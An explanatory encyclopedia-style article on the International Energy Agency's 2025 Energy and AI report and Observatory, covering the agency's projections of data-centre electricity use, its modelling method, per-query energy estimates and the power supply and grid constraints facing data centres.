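# The International Energy Agency's Energy and AI Report and Observatory

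## The agency, the report and the observatory

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris that collects energy statistics and publishes projections of energy supply and demand. In April 2025 it published *Energy and AI*, a special report on how much electricity artificial intelligence uses and what AI might do for the energy industry. The report's central projection was that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030. This became a standard figure in arguments about whether a shortage of power will hold AI back. Two months after the report, the IEA opened a website, the Energy and AI Observatory, to keep the data current. A second report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, followed in April 2026.

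A group of oil-importing industrial countries founded the agency in 1974, after the oil shock of the previous winter. Its founding treaty obliges members to hold emergency stocks of oil, but its research, including its work on AI, is not binding. The IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026) lists 32 member countries and 13 association countries. China and India, which are important to any count of data centres, are association countries. A secretariat writes the agency's reports under an executive director, who since 2015 has been the Turkish economist Fatih Birol. A notice at the front of the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) says the report gives the secretariat's views and not necessarily those of any member government. The agency's main annual report, the World Energy Outlook, sets out scenarios for the whole energy system, which the agency warns readers not to treat as forecasts.

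### Power, energy and data centres

Power is the rate at which a machine draws electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over a period. Power is measured in gigawatts (GW) and energy in terawatt-hours (TWh). A site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh. When a company announces a "1 GW data centre", it means the most power the site can draw. The energy the site uses in a year depends on how hard the equipment runs.

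A data centre is a building that houses servers, along with storage, network equipment, cooling, batteries and backup generators. Servers use about 60% of the electricity, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, though the share varies greatly with the type of site. Some companies run a small data centre for their own use (an enterprise data centre), and others rent out space to many customers (colocation). The largest sites belong mostly to hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. An average data centre draws 5 to 10 megawatts, while a large hyperscale site draws 100 megawatts or more, according to the IEA's *What the data centre and AI boom could mean* (October 2024). A 100-megawatt site running at full power all year would use about 0.9 TWh, which the IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* compares to the yearly use of 100,000 households.

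### "Electricity 2024"

In its work plan for 2025 and 2026, the IEA traces its interest in the subject to *Digitalisation and Energy*, a 2017 report with early projections of data centres' electricity use. The agency entered the argument over AI in January 2024 with *Electricity 2024* (2024), a general forecast of the world's electricity markets that includes a few pages on data centres. Its division for gas, coal and power markets produced the report. The Open Legal Blog Archive reproduces most of the data centre pages in *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024).

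The agency estimated that data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies together used about 460 TWh of electricity in 2022. It expected them to use between 620 and 1,050 TWh in 2026, with a base case of just over 800. Cryptocurrencies made up about 110 TWh of the 2022 total and about 160 TWh of the 2026 base case, which leaves roughly 350 TWh and 650 TWh respectively for data centres.

Many readers will have seen a different number in the executive summary, which the agency put online as *Global electricity demand rose moderately in 2023*. The summary mentions cryptocurrency at the start of the paragraph but, two sentences later, gives the 460 TWh as the consumption of data centres alone. It then says consumption could reach "more than 1 000 TWh" in 2026, about what Japan uses. That figure is the top of the range, includes cryptocurrency, and is one and a half times the base case for data centres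 alone, which the summary omits.

The regional figures present a second problem. The agency estimated that data centres used around 200 TWh in the United States and slightly below 100 TWh in the European Union in 2022. For China, it relied on a state research institute that expected demand to double to 400 TWh between 2020 and 2030, which implies 200 TWh in 2020. The three figures add up to about 500 TWh, more than the agency's world total, which included cryptocurrency. Some of them must therefore cover more than data centres. The agency later acknowledged this possibility for China, saying it could not tell whether the official source counted telecommunications networks.

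The agency was more careful by July 2024. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update* (2024) left out cryptocurrency and put data centres at 1 to 1.3% of the world's electricity demand in 2022, rising to between 1.5 and 3% by 2026. It also reported that existing estimates for 2022 ranged from 1.3 to 4.5% of demand in the United States and from 1.8 to 3.5% in the European Union. The "almost 4%" that the agency had given for the EU in January was above this range. The World Energy Outlook 2024, published in October, put data centres' consumption at 240 to 340 TWh for 2022, again without cryptocurrency or networks, as the International Institute of Refrigeration reports in *World Energy Outlook 2024*.

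### The energy of a ChatGPT request

The best-known number in "Electricity 2024" is a much smaller one. The agency compared a typical Google search, at 0.3 watt-hours (Wh), with a request to ChatGPT, at 2.9 Wh, and worked out that AI in all of Google's nine billion daily searches would need almost 10 TWh more electricity a year. (Strictly it would be 8.5 TWh more, since the old searches used some already.)

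The numbers almost certainly come from *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, a short 2023 commentary in the journal *Joule* by the Dutch researcher Alex de Vries. It includes the 0.3 and 2.9 Wh figures, the nine billion searches and Nvidia's 95% share of the market for AI servers. The agency's figure of 7.3 TWh for the servers that Nvidia shipped in 2023 is the midpoint of de Vries's range of 5.7 to 8.9 TWh.

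De Vries calculated the figure from estimates by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, and did not claim to have measured it. In early 2023, SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI needed 3,617 servers to run ChatGPT. If each server draws its full rated power of 6.5 kilowatts day and night, together they use 564 megawatt-hours a day. Dividing that by SemiAnalysis's guess of 195 million requests a day gives 2.9 Wh per request. De Vries sensibly wrote "at most" before this result, since servers seldom run at full power all day. The agency left out those two words and presented 2.9 Wh as an average.

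The comparison with Google has an even odder history. Alphabet's chairman had said that an exchange with a language model might cost ten times as much as a keyword search, referring to money rather than energy. De Vries took the 0.3 Wh that Google had given for a search in a 2009 blog post, multiplied it by ten to get about 3 Wh, and noted that this agreed with the other estimate.

The figure spread widely under the agency's name. AFP's *Generative AI's environmental impact in figures* (2025), a list of facts for the AI summit in Paris that February, puts each ChatGPT request at 2.9 Wh and cites the IEA for the comparison with Google. Gizmodo also called the figure the agency's estimate. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) reviewed 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 gave the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold comparison. Three quarters of the 100 articles gave a per-query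 estimate without mentioning its uncertainty or without citing a source.

The agency's later estimates are lower, and it defines more carefully what they measure. In the 2025 report, the IEA gave about 2 Wh for a text answer in test conditions, at least twice that for a large reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before it answers), and about 25 times as much for a short video. The data scientist Hannah Ritchie notes in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that the 2026 report quoted the companies' own figures for text. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of such estimates, covers a wider range.

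| Estimate | Wh per text query | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| de Vries, 2023 | 2.9 at most | ChatGPT; full server power divided by estimated requests |
| IEA, 2025 | about 2 | test conditions |
| Independent model, 2025 | about 0.3 | ChatGPT; built up from hardware and usage |
| OpenAI's chief executive, 2025 | 0.34 | average ChatGPT query |
| Google, 2025 | 0.24 | median Gemini text prompt |
| Open models in *TokWatt* | 0.03 to 1.9 | measured; depends mainly on model size |

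The energy figure for a prompt depends heavily on what is counted. Google's 0.24 Wh falls to 0.10 Wh if one counts only the chips working on the prompt and leaves out idle machines and the rest of the building.

The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* estimates that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. The energy used by the chat queries people actually send cannot have fallen that fast. The companies' figures are about a tenth of de Vries's 2.9 Wh, but that drop spans some two years, and 2.9 Wh was an upper bound. The claim is more plausible for a fixed task, which newer chips and smaller models can do with less and less energy, while users move on to larger models and longer answers.

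The agency also redid its earlier calculation of how much electricity would be needed if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search. The total is now under 4 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use. But video, reasoning and agent tasks (where a model carries out a chain of actions independently) can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text. A year earlier, the multiple for video was 25. It rose partly because the figure for a text answer fell. A 50 Wh video takes 25 times as much energy as a 2 Wh answer, but about 170 times as much as a 0.3 Wh answer. The rest of the increase comes from models that do much more work per request. *TokWatt* lists modelled estimates of tens of watt-hours for a single query to a reasoning model.

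So the per-query number is a poor guide to AI's total use and can mislead in either direction. The agency's analysts seem to have thought so from the start. Directly after the comparison with Google, "Electricity 2024" says that the number of servers sold and their rated power allow a more comprehensive forecast of AI's demand. *Energy and AI* uses this method.

### How the agency made the 2025 report

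The agency began work on the special report in early 2024. On 4 and 5 December that year it held a Global Conference on Energy and AI at its Paris headquarters, with more than 500 people from governments, the energy and technology industries and finance. The first day was a technical forum, and the second included a roundtable of ministers, executives and other decision-makers. The agency used both to gather data and comments for the report.

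"Energy and AI" came from a different part of the agency than "Electricity 2024". Laura Cozzi, director for sustainability, technology and outlooks, designed and directed the study. Thomas Spencer and Siddharth Singh were its lead authors and, according to the agency's podcast, *Everything Energy*, also led the 2026 report. Davide D'Ambrosio and Vincent Jacamon analysed data-centre demand. The acknowledgements thank six companies in particular, without specifying what each contributed: Google, Microsoft, the utility Iberdrola, the Indian renewables company ReNew, and the equipment makers Schneider Electric and Siemens Energy.

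Fifty-six outside reviewers read drafts, and more than half of them worked for companies. These included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, as well as the gas turbine maker GE Vernova, the reactor builder Westinghouse, and the oil companies Chevron and TotalEnergies. The other reviewers came mainly from governments, universities and research institutes. Among them were Jonathan Koomey, Eric Masanet and Arman Shehabi, whose 2020 paper found that data centres' electricity use grew far more slowly in the 2010s than popular forecasts implied. Sasha Luccioni, a frequent critic of the AI industry's secrecy about energy, was also a reviewer, though she worked for an AI company, Hugging Face.

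The agency probably could not have managed without the companies, because they know how heavily their servers are used and most do not publish it. Any bias from their involvement probably differs between the two halves of the report. On the demand side, most of the commercial interest favors a high estimate. Nvidia sells chips, GE Vernova sells turbines, and a hyperscaler asking for grid connections has little reason to call a growth forecast exaggerated. But Koomey and Masanet were there to challenge exaggerated forecasts, and they know the subject as well as anyone in the industry.

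Reviewers had less reason to challenge the chapters on what AI can do for the energy system. Many of the company reviewers work for firms that sell AI, supply it with equipment or hope to profit from using it, and the list includes no consumer organisation or environmental campaign group. Readers therefore have more reason to be wary of the savings in those chapters than of the report's figures for electricity use. Reviewers do not sign off on IEA reports in any case, and the agency states in its notice that contributors give no warranty.

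### The Observatory

The Observatory has two parts. The first, "Energy for AI", has interactive maps and charts of data centres' electricity use and of digital infrastructure by region, along with data on the pipeline of planned sites. The numbers are the agency's own estimates, from the same line of research as the report. The second, "AI for energy", is a collection of case studies, with 20 at the launch in June 2025. The IEA chose these after a public call for submissions. For example, schools in Stockholm and a campus in Pune use AI to run their heating and cooling. Steel and cement plants in Czechia, Spain and the United States use it to save gas and recover waste heat. Other case studies cover the design of gas turbines and the search for minerals and battery materials.

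The agency's staff wrote up the cases from material supplied by industry partners in energy and technology, and companies do not usually submit their failures when asked for examples. The collection is good evidence that people use AI for these purposes, but it cannot show how much a typical plant would save.

For the year after the launch, the IEA intended to add more detailed data on planned data centres and their power needs, and to survey energy companies for further case studies. The 2026 report included a survey. It also introduced satellite data, which the agency now uses to track the construction of large AI data centres and the gas plants beside them. The IEA has also used the Observatory's data in talks between governments and industry, which it has hosted since April 2025 with Canada, the G7 chair that year.

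### Birol's statements on AI

Fatih Birol has done much of the agency's public speaking, and AI has become more prominent in it over time. Latitude Media reported that the theme of the World Energy Outlook launch in October 2024 was a world "moving at speed into the Age of Electricity". AI played a minor part at the launch, and the agency's analysts ranked data centres well behind electric cars, air conditioning and industry as causes of growing electricity demand.

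Birol announced the Observatory to an audience of heads of government at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The foreword to *Energy and AI*, published that April, contains the line most people quote, "There is no AI without energy – specifically electricity", and adds a few paragraphs later that other sources of demand are growing faster. On publication day, Birol said that AI is a tool and that its effects depend on how people use it, according to Macao News. When the Observatory opened in June, he called AI one of the most important technologies of our time and stressed the need for reliable data.

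The tone had changed by November 2025, when the agency launched its next World Energy Outlook. Birol credited data centres and AI with helping to push up electricity use in rich countries, where it had been flat for years, and pointed out that the world would spend more on data centres that year (about $580 billion) than on oil supply ($540 billion). The agency's projection for 2030 hardly moved over the same period. Investment, however, had exceeded what anyone expected in 2024. By April 2026 the agency was writing about shortages of chips and turbines, local opposition to new sites and the effect of data centres on household electricity prices.

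## How the agency estimates and projects data-centre demand

The agency's demand model starts from the number of servers because outsiders do not know how many tasks AI performs or how much electricity each one takes. Market research firms track server shipments, and engineers know roughly how much power a server draws. For *Energy and AI*, the IEA adapted a method that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had developed over two decades.

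### From shipments to terawatt-hours

The agency's main input is a series of yearly server shipments from the research firm IDC, which runs from 2019 to 2028 and includes several years of forecasts. The agency checks the series against other sources, including the research firms Omdia and SemiAnalysis. It calculates the stock of servers in use by adding up past shipments and subtracting retired servers. About a third of the growth in this stock to 2030 comes from servers staying in service longer. The agency estimates the number of storage drives from drive shipments, and the amount of network equipment from the number of ports on the servers.

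How much power a server draws depends on how hard it is working:

`P = P_idle + u × (P_max − P_idle)`

Here P_max is the most power the server draws in operation, which can differ from the rated power in its specifications. P_idle is the power it draws when switched on but doing no useful work. Idle power has fallen from around 60% of rated power in 2010 to around 35% in modern servers. Utilisation, u, is the share of the server's computing capacity in use. It averages below 20% in small enterprise data centres and up to 50% in hyperscale ones.

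The agency then adds up the equipment in each type of data centre and multiplies by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment:

`E = 8.76 × Σ (P_servers + P_storage + P_network) × PUE`

The sum covers enterprise, colocation and hyperscale sites. The factor 8.76 converts average power in gigawatts into terawatt-hours a year. The average power usage effectiveness (PUE) in 2024 was 1.41, so each kilowatt-hour used for computing required another 0.41 kWh for cooling, power equipment and lighting. Hyperscale sites averaged 1.14 and enterprise sites 1.92.

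A made-up example shows how much these terms matter. A server draws 1,000 watts at most and 350 watts when idle. In a hyperscale site at 50% utilisation, it draws 675 watts, or about 770 with overhead. In an enterprise site at 20% utilisation, it draws 480 watts, or about 920 with overhead. The enterprise server does two-fifths of the work but uses more electricity, so it needs three times as much electricity per unit of computing. Companies moved their work to larger sites between 2005 and 2015, which is a large part of why data centres' electricity consumption grew by only 3% a year in that period. It grew by 10% a year from 2015 to 2024. The agency thinks most of the savings from moving to larger sites have already happened.

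Readers can check the headline figures in the same way. The agency estimates that data centres consumed 415 TWh in 2024, an average draw of 47 GW, and had an installed capacity of 97 GW. The load factor, which is average draw divided by installed capacity, was therefore 49%. For 2030 the agency projects consumption of 945 TWh, an average of 108 GW, from 226 GW of capacity, which gives a load factor of 48%. The projected increase in consumption therefore comes entirely from added capacity.

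AI would tend to raise the load factor, because accelerated servers (those with graphics processors or similar chips) are already heavily used. But the agency also expects conventional servers to waste less power when idle, which would lower it. If the agency assumed a load factor ten percentage points higher in 2030, its projection for the same buildings and machines would rise by about 200 TWh.

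### Why even past consumption is an estimate

Very few governments require data centres to publish comprehensive figures for their electricity use. The European Union has gone furthest, with yearly reporting on 31 metrics. Reporting is voluntary in most places, and most companies do not give a separate figure for their data centres. The agency's figure of 415 TWh for 2024 therefore comes from the same model as its projection of 945 TWh for 2030.

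Much of the disagreement over past consumption comes from confusing capacity with load. A developer may announce the maximum a site could draw if it were full of servers, but operators fill new sites gradually, and some never fill up. Even installed equipment runs well below its limit. An analyst who assumed that all 97 GW of capacity ran at full power in 2024 would arrive at 850 TWh, about twice the agency's figure. Some analysts also use out-of-date PUE values. For 2023, the highest published estimate is three times the agency's figure of about 360 TWh.

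According to the IEA, careful studies that combine several sources produce estimates close to its own. The evidence is a review by George Kamiya and Vlad Coroamă. Kamiya also helped with the analysis and drafting of the IEA's report, and Coroamă reviewed it, so the agreement is not fully independent.

Company reports provide a better check, though a partial one. Spencer and Singh, in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, put the combined electricity consumption of Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at 110 TWh in 2024, up 20% on the year before. In the agency's model, consumption at hyperscale and colocation sites together grew by 19% that year. The comparison includes colocation sites because hyperscalers rent a good deal of space in them. However, the agency had to work out Amazon's electricity use from figures on its water use.

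AI's share of data-centre electricity consumption is even harder to estimate. The agency uses the consumption of accelerated servers as a proxy, which gives 15% of the total in 2024, or about 62 TWh. But some AI models run on conventional servers, and some accelerated servers do scientific computing unrelated to AI. The figure also excludes electricity used by the cooling and network equipment that accelerated servers need. Better reporting by site would not be enough to determine AI's share, because colocation companies often cannot tell what their customers' machines are doing.

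The agency has asked for better information on how demand for AI translates into demand for energy, common definitions and methods, and wider access to data. The most important data are shipments of both kinds of server, the power of installed equipment, and the pipeline of planned sites. These data are mostly available only under expensive licences. The agency relies on such licences itself, so outsiders can follow its equations but cannot easily rerun the model. For utilisation, idle power and PUE, the agency says industry averages by country and type of site would be enough, which should make the request easier for companies to accept.

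### The Base Case

The Base Case, the report's main projection, assumes current regulation and follows the industry's shipment forecasts to 2028. After that the agency extrapolates the trend, including for the last two years to 2030.

The number of servers grows by more than 60% between 2024 and 2030, but their total power capacity grows faster. A server with two accelerator chips has a rated power below 2 kilowatts, while one with eight can exceed 10. Accelerated servers make up less than a tenth of all servers in 2030, yet their total capacity grows almost fivefold, against 1.8 times for conventional servers. AI is the largest cause of the extra 530 TWh of electricity use, but not the only one. Accelerated servers' use rises by 30% a year and accounts for almost half of the increase. Conventional servers contribute about 20%, and storage, networks, cooling and other overhead make up the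 rest.

| Region | 2024, TWh | 2030, TWh | Increase, TWh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 183 | 426 | 243 |
| China | 102 | 277 | 175 |
| Europe | 68 | 113 | 45 |
| Rest of the world | 63 | 130 | 67 |
| World | 416 | 946 | 530 |

The United States and China account for nearly 80% of the increase. Data centres in the United States used about 540 kilowatt-hours per person in 2024, and the agency expects more than 1,200 in 2030. The figure for Africa stays below 2 kilowatt-hours per person.

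The agency estimates the world's equipment first and then divides it among regions, so its regional figures always add up to the world total, unlike those in "Electricity 2024". It divides the equipment mainly using IDC's data on regional markets, and fills in detail from data-centre revenues and a World Bank index of digital adoption from 2016. It also assumes that servers everywhere have the lifetimes, power draw and utilisation found in US research. The regional totals are therefore less certain than the world total, especially for China, where the agency says that large gaps in the data remain. It now estimates that China's data centres used 62 TWh in 2020, whereas the Chinese forecast it relied on in "Electricity 2024" implied about 200 TWh.

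The increase is modest relative to the world's total electricity use. Data centres used about 1.5% of all electricity in 2024 and would use just under 3% in 2030. They would account for about a tenth of the growth in demand over that period, less than electric vehicles, household appliances, air conditioning or non-heavy industry.

Data centres' share of the growth in electricity demand varies so much between countries mainly because total demand is growing at different rates. In emerging and developing economies, where electricity use is rising quickly for many reasons, data centres make up around 5% of the growth. In advanced economies, where demand had hardly changed for decades, they make up more than 20%. In the United States the share is nearly half, and by 2030 the country would use more electricity for data centres than for making aluminium, steel, cement, chemicals and all other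 energy-intensive goods combined.

### The sensitivity cases

The agency also modelled three alternatives to the Base Case. It does not assign them probabilities, and it describes all its figures for 2035 as exploratory.

| Case | Main assumptions | 2030, TWh | 2035, TWh | Capacity in 2035, GW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | Current regulation, industry shipment forecasts | 946 | 1,193 | 277 |
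| Lift-Off | Faster uptake of AI, no shortage of advanced chips, more choice over where to build | 1,264 | 1,719 | 404 |
| High Efficiency | Same services as the Base Case, with better software, hardware and buildings | 792 | 972 | 221 |
| Headwinds | Slower uptake, trouble making money from AI, local bottlenecks | 669 | 707 | 160 |

The load factor stays between 47% and 50% in every case, so almost all of the difference in projected consumption between cases comes from how much equipment companies install. In the Lift-Off Case, data centres use 4.4% of the world's electricity in 2035. In the Headwinds Case, they use less than 2%, and consumption levels off after 2030 because more efficient equipment offsets most of the remaining growth. Even in this case, consumption is 60% higher in 2030 than in 2024.

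The agency presents the High Efficiency Case as the result of more efficient software, specialised chips and a move from enterprise sites to larger ones, but the move in its data tables is extreme. Enterprise capacity falls from 27 GW in 2024 to 3 GW in 2030, while in the Base Case it doubles to 55 GW. Companies would have to abandon almost nine-tenths of their own data-centre capacity within six years. In 2035, enterprise sites use 224 TWh less than in the Base Case, which is about equal to the whole saving. Better chips and software help hyperscale and colocation sites take on the enterprise sites' work while using about as much electricity as in the Base Case. If the move were slower, much of the saving would not be achieved by 2030.

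### How efficiency enters the model

The formula accounts for some efficiency gains directly. In the Base Case, average PUE falls from 1.41 to 1.29 by 2030, mainly through better cooling, which saves around 90 TWh. Conventional servers use less power when idle. The agency sees less room for operational savings in accelerated servers because their owners already keep them busy.

The larger gains come from doing more computing per watt and needing less computing per task. Performance per watt in leading AI chips has risen by roughly 30 to 40% a year over the past decade, according to Spencer and Singh, who also cite research finding that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance has halved about every eight months. In 2025 the agency rated efficient algorithms and small, task-specific models among the most promising ways to save energy, and expected both to be in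 wide use by 2030.

The formula includes the power chips use but not the amount of computing they do. If a new chip does twice the work for the same power, the agency's projection changes only if buyers then order fewer chips. The shipment forecasts therefore rest on an unstated assumption that customers will use much more computing as it gets cheaper.

It is not yet clear what the planned computing capacity will be used for. Simple text prompts would need little electricity even if they were as numerous as all internet searches, so Spencer and Singh conclude that most of the capacity must be for other work, such as training, video or agents. They note that no company that publishes its energy use per query has also published a breakdown of its future capacity. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of slides for the agency, likewise infers from the level of investment and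 projected consumption that new uses such as AI agents will surge.

That argument derives the demand from the servers, so it cannot also be evidence that the demand will come. If customers wanted less computing, companies would presumably order fewer servers, and the result would be closer to the Headwinds Case.

### Other estimates

The closest comparison is the Berkeley laboratory's December 2024 report on US data centres, which uses nearly the same method. It estimated US consumption at 176 TWh in 2023, compared with the agency's 154 TWh, and projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028. If consumption in the agency's US projection grows at a steady rate to 2030, it reaches about 320 TWh in 2028, just below Berkeley's range.

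Part of the gap comes from the lower starting point, and the rest comes mostly from assumptions about how many machines are shipped and how operators run them. Berkeley's researchers varied both assumptions to produce their range, while the agency's Base Case follows a single industry outlook that accounts for supply limits. The agency's figure for the United States is low compared with the projections from Berkeley, which designed the method, although critics of AI often treat the figure as alarming.

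Worldwide, the spread is much wider. The IEA compared scenarios published since 2020 and found that the highest for 2030 was about seven times the lowest and close to twice the agency's own Lift-Off Case, so it would be around 2,500 TWh. The agency called this literature "highly divergent, difficult to interpret and confusing". Many of the differences come from the same choices that make estimates of past demand differ: what counts as capacity, how hard the equipment runs and how much overhead to add.

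Projections based on announced projects can have the largest errors. In Texas, requests to connect large users to the grid, most of them data centres, passed 230 GW in January 2026. That is more than the data-centre capacity the Base Case projects for the entire world in 2030, and nearly three times the state's record peak demand. Developers often apply in several places for a project they will build once, if at all. Server shipments are a better guide because someone has to pay for the machines, although forecasts of shipments can also be wrong.

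### How the projection has held up

Data centres' electricity use rose by 17% in 2025 to 485 TWh, while the world's total electricity demand rose by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Consumption in AI-focused data centres, those with large numbers of accelerated servers, rose by 50%. The IEA described the 485 TWh total as in line with its projections.

This agreement is limited confirmation because the 2025 figure is also a modelled estimate. When the agency produced that estimate, no hyperscaler had published its electricity use for the year. The agreement mainly suggests that manufacturers shipped about as many servers as forecasters had expected.

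Spencer and Singh kept the Base Case almost unchanged, at about 950 TWh in 2030. Reaching that from 485 TWh in 2025 requires growth of about 14% a year. If growth stayed at its 2025 rate of 17%, consumption in 2030 would be about 1,060 TWh. In the Base Case, AI-focused data centres use around 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times their 2025 level. This figure is not comparable with the 15% share for 2024, which covered only the accelerated servers' own electricity use.

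Investment has risen much faster than the electricity projection. In 2025 the agency expected the world's yearly spending on data centres to pass $800 billion shortly before 2030. By early 2026, a handful of large technology and cloud companies had announced $715 billion of capital spending for that year alone. Spencer and Singh say the projection was left unchanged because of physical shortages. Analysts estimate that factories can make enough high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, for at most 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, roughly the rate of growth already in the Base Case. Memory prices also rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, so higher prices probably account for some of the extra spending.

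The agency revised the other cases more than the Base Case. The Lift-Off Case now stays closer to the Base Case until 2030, because the shortages make very fast growth less likely. The High Efficiency and Headwinds Cases now drop below the Base Case later than before, because much construction is already under way and companies are adopting AI agents and other energy-intensive uses. The agency thinks consumption could exceed its earlier expectations after 2030, when new factories and power equipment should have eased the shortages.

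The agency's latest projection, from November 2026, is that data centres will use roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026). It comes from the World Energy Outlook's Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on policies that governments have adopted or announced. The projection is about 5% above the Base Case, a small difference compared with the gap of almost 600 TWh between the highest and lowest of the 2025 cases.

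## Where the power would come from and whether it limits AI

The grid loses some electricity on the way to its users, so power stations have to generate more than data centres consume. In the Base Case they generate over 1,000 TWh for data centres in 2030 and 1,300 TWh in 2035, up from 460 TWh in 2024. Renewables provide about half of the increase. The first two columns of figures below come from the IEA's 2025 report and the last from Spencer and Singh's 2026 update.

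| Source | Share of supply, 2024 | Added by 2035, TWh | Supply in 2030, updated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renewables | 27% | over 450 | 360 TWh |
| Natural gas | 26% | 175 | about 340 TWh |
| Nuclear | 15% | about 175 | nearly 120 TWh |
| Coal | 30% | little; rises to 2030, then falls | about 20% of the total |

Until 2030, gas and coal together supply over 40% of the added electricity, partly because existing plants can run for more hours. Most of the extra nuclear output comes later, and the IEA expects the first small modular reactors to start up around 2030. In the United States, gas adds the most supply to 2030, at more than 130 TWh, and renewables add 110 TWh. In China, coal and renewables each add about 90 TWh. Most Chinese data centres are in the east, which depends on coal.

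Spencer and Singh expect 340 TWh from gas in 2030, while the 2025 report's figures imply just under 300 TWh even by 2035. The demand projection hardly changed between the two reports, but the number of gas plants that companies plan to build for American data centres rose.

### Contracted power and physical power

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all report buying enough renewable electricity to cover 100% of their use. Yet gas supplies over 40% of the electricity that American data centres run on. Both can be true because a company can buy renewable electricity through a power purchase agreement (PPA) without its data centres running on it. The buyer agrees to pay a generator a fixed price for many years, usually for a yearly volume of electricity. The generator may be in another region, and the data centre still uses whatever its local grid supplies.

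A data centre that draws a constant 100 megawatts uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year. If it bought exactly that much solar power in the United States, the solar output would cover only about 40% of its demand hour by hour. Other customers would use the midday surplus, and other power stations would supply the data centre at night. The company's accounts would show 100% solar, although other sources supplied about 525 gigawatt-hours of the site's electricity each year. The IEA's supply mix counts the electricity physically supplied.

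Google and Microsoft aim to match their electricity use with low-emissions power in every hour by 2030. The IEA modelled what this would cost with wind, solar and batteries in more than 100 regions. In the United States, matching 80% of hourly demand costs about $80 per megawatt-hour, roughly what industry pays for grid power, but matching 99% costs over 50% more. In China, matching 99% costs only 5% more than grid power because equipment is cheaper there.

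Contracts can still change what gets built. Technology companies signed about 40% of the world's corporate renewable power purchase agreements in 2025. They have also made firm agreements for 7.1 GW from existing nuclear plants, including the restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Their agreements for small modular reactors total 45 GW, but most are loose arrangements without committed financing. The 2025 Base Case includes only about 20 GW of new nuclear capacity of any kind for data centres between 2030 and 2035.

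### Why the grid takes longer than the building

A company can build a data centre in one to two years. Before the data centre can connect to the grid, the grid operator has to study whether the network can carry the load and what upgrades it would need. The company waits in a queue for this study, often behind wind farms, batteries and factories. The IEA gives an average wait of one to three years in the United States, but up to seven in northern Virginia and up to ten in the Netherlands.

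A faster application process does not help if the nearby lines are already full. The grid company then has to build new transmission lines, which takes four to eight years in advanced economies and two to four in emerging ones. Transformers, which change the voltage, take two to three years to arrive, though a company can order them while it waits for permits. If the region is also short of generating capacity, a utility that orders a gas turbine today may wait around five years for it.

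Data centres are only part of the reason for the turbine shortage. Orders rose by 70% in 2025, but buyers outside the United States placed nearly 60% of them, mostly for purposes other than data centres. Of the 54 GW that American buyers ordered, Spencer and Singh could trace about 10% directly to data centres. Another 24 GW went to states where data centres are numerous or growing fast. Manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW a year and are expanding cautiously after a long slump in orders.

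The delays matter more because nearly half of American data-centre capacity is in five regional clusters. The largest, in northern Virginia, had more than 5 GW installed and another 3 GW under development when the IEA published its 2025 report. It grew around an early internet exchange, and tax exemptions and a skilled workforce have continued to attract companies. AI models can be trained far from users, so new AI sites could in principle go wherever there is spare power, but Spencer and Singh found that 19 of 21 very large American AI sites were within 65 kilometres of the centre of a city of at least 100,000 people.

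### How many projects are at risk

The IEA estimates that grid constraints could delay around 20% of the data-centre capacity planned for construction by 2030, its best-known figure on this subject. Its analysts compared the locations of planned data centres with local congestion, grid policies and connection times, then built several scenarios for how many sites would connect late. The IEA published a brief explanation without stating how long a delay would have to be to count or how far apart the scenarios were, so 20% is best read as a rough judgement.

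The Base Case, the report's headline projection, adds about 129 GW between 2024 and 2030. If a fifth of that, or 26 GW, were delayed past 2030, consumption in that year would be about 110 TWh lower at the report's usual load factor, which is roughly one year's growth. The delay would hurt the companies concerned, but AI's electricity use would still have doubled since 2024.

### Onsite gas

Rather than wait for the grid, some developers have announced or begun gas plants to supply data centres directly. These plants total more than 100 GW, nearly all in the United States. Spencer and Singh used satellite images to check 63 of these projects, totalling 50 GW. By February 2026, builders had cleared land or put up structures for about a fifth of that capacity, and another 5% was complete or nearly so. The sites for the remaining three-quarters showed no activity.

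Onsite generation (power plants built at the data centre) also requires more capacity than the data centre uses. Data centres typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, while a single gas turbine is available 85 to 95% of the time. Suppose a 1 GW site has ten 100 MW turbines, each available 95% of the time and failing independently. All ten will be available at once only 60% of the time. With fourteen turbines, at least ten will be available 99.96% of the time, which still leaves the site short of power for about four hours a year. Spencer and Singh estimate that sites need 30 to 70% extra capacity. Spare turbines don't help if the gas pipeline fails, so a site may also need stored fuel.

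All this makes onsite power expensive. It costs about $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour in the United States if turbines are available 85% of the time, while large industrial users in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. In Europe, where gas costs more, onsite power costs $190 to $300. Many developers will pay anyway. An extra $100 per megawatt-hour would cost a 1 GW site about $600 million a year, but an advanced AI site of that size costs $40 to $50 billion to build and sits idle until it has power.

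Onsite plants may not be faster than the grid, because they need the same scarce turbines as everyone else. Spencer and Singh expect 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas by 2030, so most of the 100 GW would not exist by then. After subtracting spare capacity, those plants could meet 9 to 20 GW of demand. In the United States, onsite projects would cover 6 to 13% of the growth in data-centre capacity.

### Batteries and flexible operation

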